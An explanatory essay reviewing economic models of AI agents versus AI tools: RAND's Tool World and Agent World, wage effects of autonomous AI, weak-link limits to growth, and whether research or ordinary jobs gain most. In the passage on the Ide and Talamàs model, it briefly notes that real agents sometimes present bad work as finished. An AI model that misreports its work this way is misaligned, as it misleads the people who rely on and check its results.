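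Tool World grew faster than Agent World in about 2 percent of runs, by around 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma explains that agents in these runs were inefficient and short of computing power. The formulas suggest another reason. AI tools make human researchers more productive in Tool World, but the formula for research in Agent World omits this gain, so an Agent World with very few agents can do less research.

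### The missing case of supervised agents

Most agents in use today do much of a job alone and have a person check the result, so they fit neither Tool World nor Agent World. The RAND model can't estimate how much such agents would add to growth, because it sets independent AI labour to zero in Tool World and assumes that supervision takes no time in Agent World.

A simple extension suggests that the missing case, in which people supervise AI agents, could be very productive. If each worker supervised seven agents instead of doing the job, and each agent were as productive as one person, labour would rise sevenfold. Output would rise about 3.5 times, even without more capital or better technology. That is roughly the average gap between RAND's two worlds, with a person still overseeing every agent. Growth from this source would stop once everyone was supervising as many agents as they could,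 unless better agents needed less checking.

Tool World also understates what assistants can do. In its formulas, AI tools help researchers but have no direct effect on anyone else, so software that doubled an accountant's output would add nothing. Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14 to 60 percent in a range of occupations. If every worker became 14 percent more productive, output would rise by about 9 percent, three times the total gain the model projects for Tool World by 2045.

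Agent World errs in the opposite direction by assuming that its agents are safe and do what people want, and that society adopts them without mass unemployment or political opposition. Sytsma presents the result as an upper bound on the economic gain, not a forecast.

Sytsma also calculates that the other advantages of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to make up for the lost growth, depending on the planner's aversion to risk. If an AI catastrophe would cost 50 times a year's output, restricting AI to tools would have to reduce the probability of catastrophe by 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. These figures ignore growth after 2045. Including it raises the required benefit to between 2.4 and 7.7 times annual output.

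### Who gains when AI can work alone

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) study agents that can work alone but ask people for help when they get stuck. Their model describes an economy at one moment, so it shows who earns what but not how fast output grows.

Every task in the model comes with a problem, and all levels of difficulty from 0 to 1 are equally likely. A person with knowledge of 0.6 can solve 60 percent of problems, and each solved problem produces one unit of output. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who take the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people, called solvers. Each request takes a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer.

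AI may enter this economy in two forms. Non-autonomous AI can only act as a solver that helps human workers, while autonomous AI can also take on tasks itself. Ide and Talamàs assume there is more computing power than people can use for help.

Suppose that h is 1/2 and that AI can solve 85 percent of problems. A worker with no knowledge needs help with every problem, so one AI solver can support two such workers, and together they produce 1.7. If AI can only assist, some computers stand idle and competition drives the price of using one to zero. The two workers then split the full 1.7 and earn 0.85 each. If AI can also work alone, an AI solver could produce 0.85 by itself, so a firm has to pay 0.85 to use one as a helper. That leaves 0.85 for the two workers, or 0.425 each.

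The effect is the opposite for the most knowledgeable person, who can solve every problem. She can support about 13.3 AI workers because they need help with only 15 percent of their problems. They produce 13.3 units and cost 11.3, so she keeps 2. If AI can only assist, she has to hire people instead, and their wages are higher because AI can help them for free.

The table gives the full solution for this case, assuming that people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that there is enough computing power for three agents per person.

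| | No AI | AI that only assists | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Wage of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Average wage | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Total output per person | 0.69 | 0.87 | 3.26 |

Autonomous AI produces almost four times as much as AI that only assists, because every computer is in use. But the average wage is lower, and 2.55 of the 3.26 units of output go to the computers' owners. A tax of about 6 percent on that income would raise people's average income to its level with assistive AI. The case for restricting autonomy to protect wages is therefore weak if a government can collect such a tax, and much stronger if it can't.

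Ide and Talamàs prove that the general pattern does not depend on these numbers. Output is always higher with autonomous AI, and the most knowledgeable people prefer it. The least knowledgeable never do better with it than with AI that only assists, and they can end up worse off than with no AI. If autonomous AI solved only 42.5 percent of problems in this example, only the most knowledgeable people would gain.

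The model fits some evidence that otherwise looks contradictory. Studies of AI assistants, including one in customer support, mostly find that the least skilled workers improve the most. But after ChatGPT's release, job postings for entry-level office work fell while postings for executives rose. Ide and Talamàs suggest that the studies measured AI as an assistant, while employers treated it as a substitute for junior staff. Job postings also respond to interest rates and the wider economy, so they are weaker evidence than the studies.

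In this model, an agent can always tell when it is stuck, and an unsolved problem does no harm beyond the lost output. Real agents sometimes present bad work as finished, so people also have to spend time checking the solutions that agents submit. This checking would reduce the advantage of autonomous AI, but the model can't be used to estimate by how much.

### Weak links

In both models, AI can take over human work completely, which leaves out the possibility that some tasks will keep needing people. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that these tasks, which they call weak links, would hold back everything else. For example, a restaurant with unlimited free cooking still can't serve more customers than its waiters can handle.

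Suppose machines become infinitely productive at some set of tasks and nothing else changes. Jones and Tonetti show that output then rises by a factor of only

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of today's costs that goes on those tasks, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set σ at 0.3, which means that tasks are poor substitutes. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Unlimited free cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by about 19 percent.

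In this calculation, nobody changes jobs. If AI did all the cognitive work, many of the people who used to do it would become nurses or electricians, which would strengthen the weak links. The last column of the table shows the other extreme, in which every worker and machine freed by automation moves to the remaining tasks and is as productive there as those already doing them.

| Tasks that AI does without limit | Share of today's costs | Output if nobody moves | Output if everyone moves |
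|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.78 times |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |

The true figure should lie between the two columns, which are very far apart in the last row. Where it falls depends on how quickly people can retrain, which neither calculation measures. In both columns, most of the gain comes only after AI has taken over the great majority of tasks. If the remaining 5 percent consisted of people checking what AI does, the last row would also describe an economy that kept human approval everywhere.

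There is some historical evidence that breadth matters. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used machines for any new tasks, at least 87 percent of the growth in productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

One weakness of the estimate is that Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to judge how many tasks each industry had automated and when. The result also depends on σ, and the lost growth falls to 57 percent when σ is 0.1.

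Their projections of future growth vary even more. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with constant growth (19 percent in the paper's January version). If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and income becomes infinite in about 2060. This means that growth in the model has no upper limit once AI has automated the last weak links, though no real economy could reach infinite income.

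*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review, found that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth if AI can replace people in most or all tasks. AI forecasters disagree mainly about when that will happen. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues, in reply to Jones and Tonetti, that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in their fastest scenario, because automation will come sooner than they assume. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces the disagreement largely to weak links. Historical data can't settle the disagreement, because no earlier machine could take over tasks as varied as those AI agents now do.

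Because of weak links, an economy might face serious risks from AI years before it sees much extra growth. As Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a large gain in growth requires AI to take over the vast majority of tasks, but breaking a single link can do great damage. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system.

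### Research or ordinary jobs?

AI companies often predict that the largest gains will come from automating research, but Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argue that most of the value will come from automating ordinary jobs. Which of them is right affects how much authority AI needs. Much of the research on AI can take place in a sealed workspace with plenty of computing power, but selling houses or running a warehouse requires access to customers, payments and equipment.

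Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is that research explains little of past growth. Output per hour of work in the United States grew about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute about 0.4 points of that, roughly 20 percent, to public and private research. About half of the growth came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest from better management, experience and the spread of existing knowledge. The United States also spends more on capital investment, about $5 trillion a year, than on private research, about $1 trillion.

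They also find that output responds more strongly to labour than to research. A 10 percent increase in labour raises output by about 6 percent, while they estimate that the same increase in research raises it by about 1.2 percent. Even if research caused all productivity growth, as some economists assume, the research figure would be only about 3 percent.

However, the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a 10 percent increase in all labour takes far more workers than a 10 percent increase in research labour. Their own figures imply that each dollar spent on research labour adds about four times as much output as a dollar spent on labour in general, or ten times as much on the more generous assumption. If agents are scarce, society would therefore gain most by using the first ones for research, although ordinary jobs offer more in total once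 there are enough agents to fill them. Erdil and Barnett add that a company captures only part of the value of its research, so it may earn more from ordinary work even when society would gain more from research.

They also doubt that AI will automate research first. Their review of medical scientists' tasks suggested that research takes more than reasoning, and an AI able to do every part of research could probably do most other jobs too.

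AI companies might automate AI research long before nursing or retail, even if those industries employ far more people. AI research needs little physical work, its researchers are expensive, and a wrong idea usually wastes only some computing time. Few laws require a person to do it, and AI companies understand this job better than any other. Faster AI research could also matter more for military power than you'd expect from its share of the economy.

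AI progress might even speed itself up, as better AI finds further improvements. Erdil and Barnett think this loop would probably stall because researchers also need experiments, which take computing power. They use the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.7, which comes from labour and capital in American manufacturing. If thinking accounts for half the cost of AI research and becomes free, while the computing power for experiments stays fixed, progress speeds up only about fivefold. They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself. If it is 1 or above, the formula sets no limit on the speedup.

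One of their arguments is weaker now than when they wrote. They noted that AI coding tools had sped up research only marginally. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and predicts that they will automate most AI research within a few years. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, which is also more than a marginal gain. That is still well below the fivefold limit, so it doesn't show that experiments have stopped being a constraint.

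Research without a clear test of success remains harder for AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers leading AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended AI research. If people have to keep choosing the questions and judging the answers, they will limit how much AI can speed up this work too.

### How fast institutions change

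Companies, professions and governments also have to change before AI can do most of an economy's work. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

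A delay of this kind would greatly reduce the gains in RAND's model. In most of its simulations, Agent World starts to pull ahead within 10 to 15 years, and by 2045 the gap is often very large. If laws and habits held back the use of agents for another ten years, most of the extra output would arrive after 2045.

Giving AI more authority can't remove every such delay. A city could let an AI approve building permits in a minute and still not get more homes if its zoning laws ban apartments. Other delays exist because the law reserves a decision for people, as with prescriptions outside Utah's pilot programmes, and letting AI make the decision could remove those delays.

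Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who identify a bottleneck without asking how to relieve it. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, the researchers want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change to accept the results. Reforms like these could speed up growth whether AI works alone or only advises.

The argument from institutions is strongest in fields such as medicine and construction, where a company can't operate without licences and inspections. It is weaker in software, where a new company can organise itself around AI agents from the start and take customers from slower rivals.
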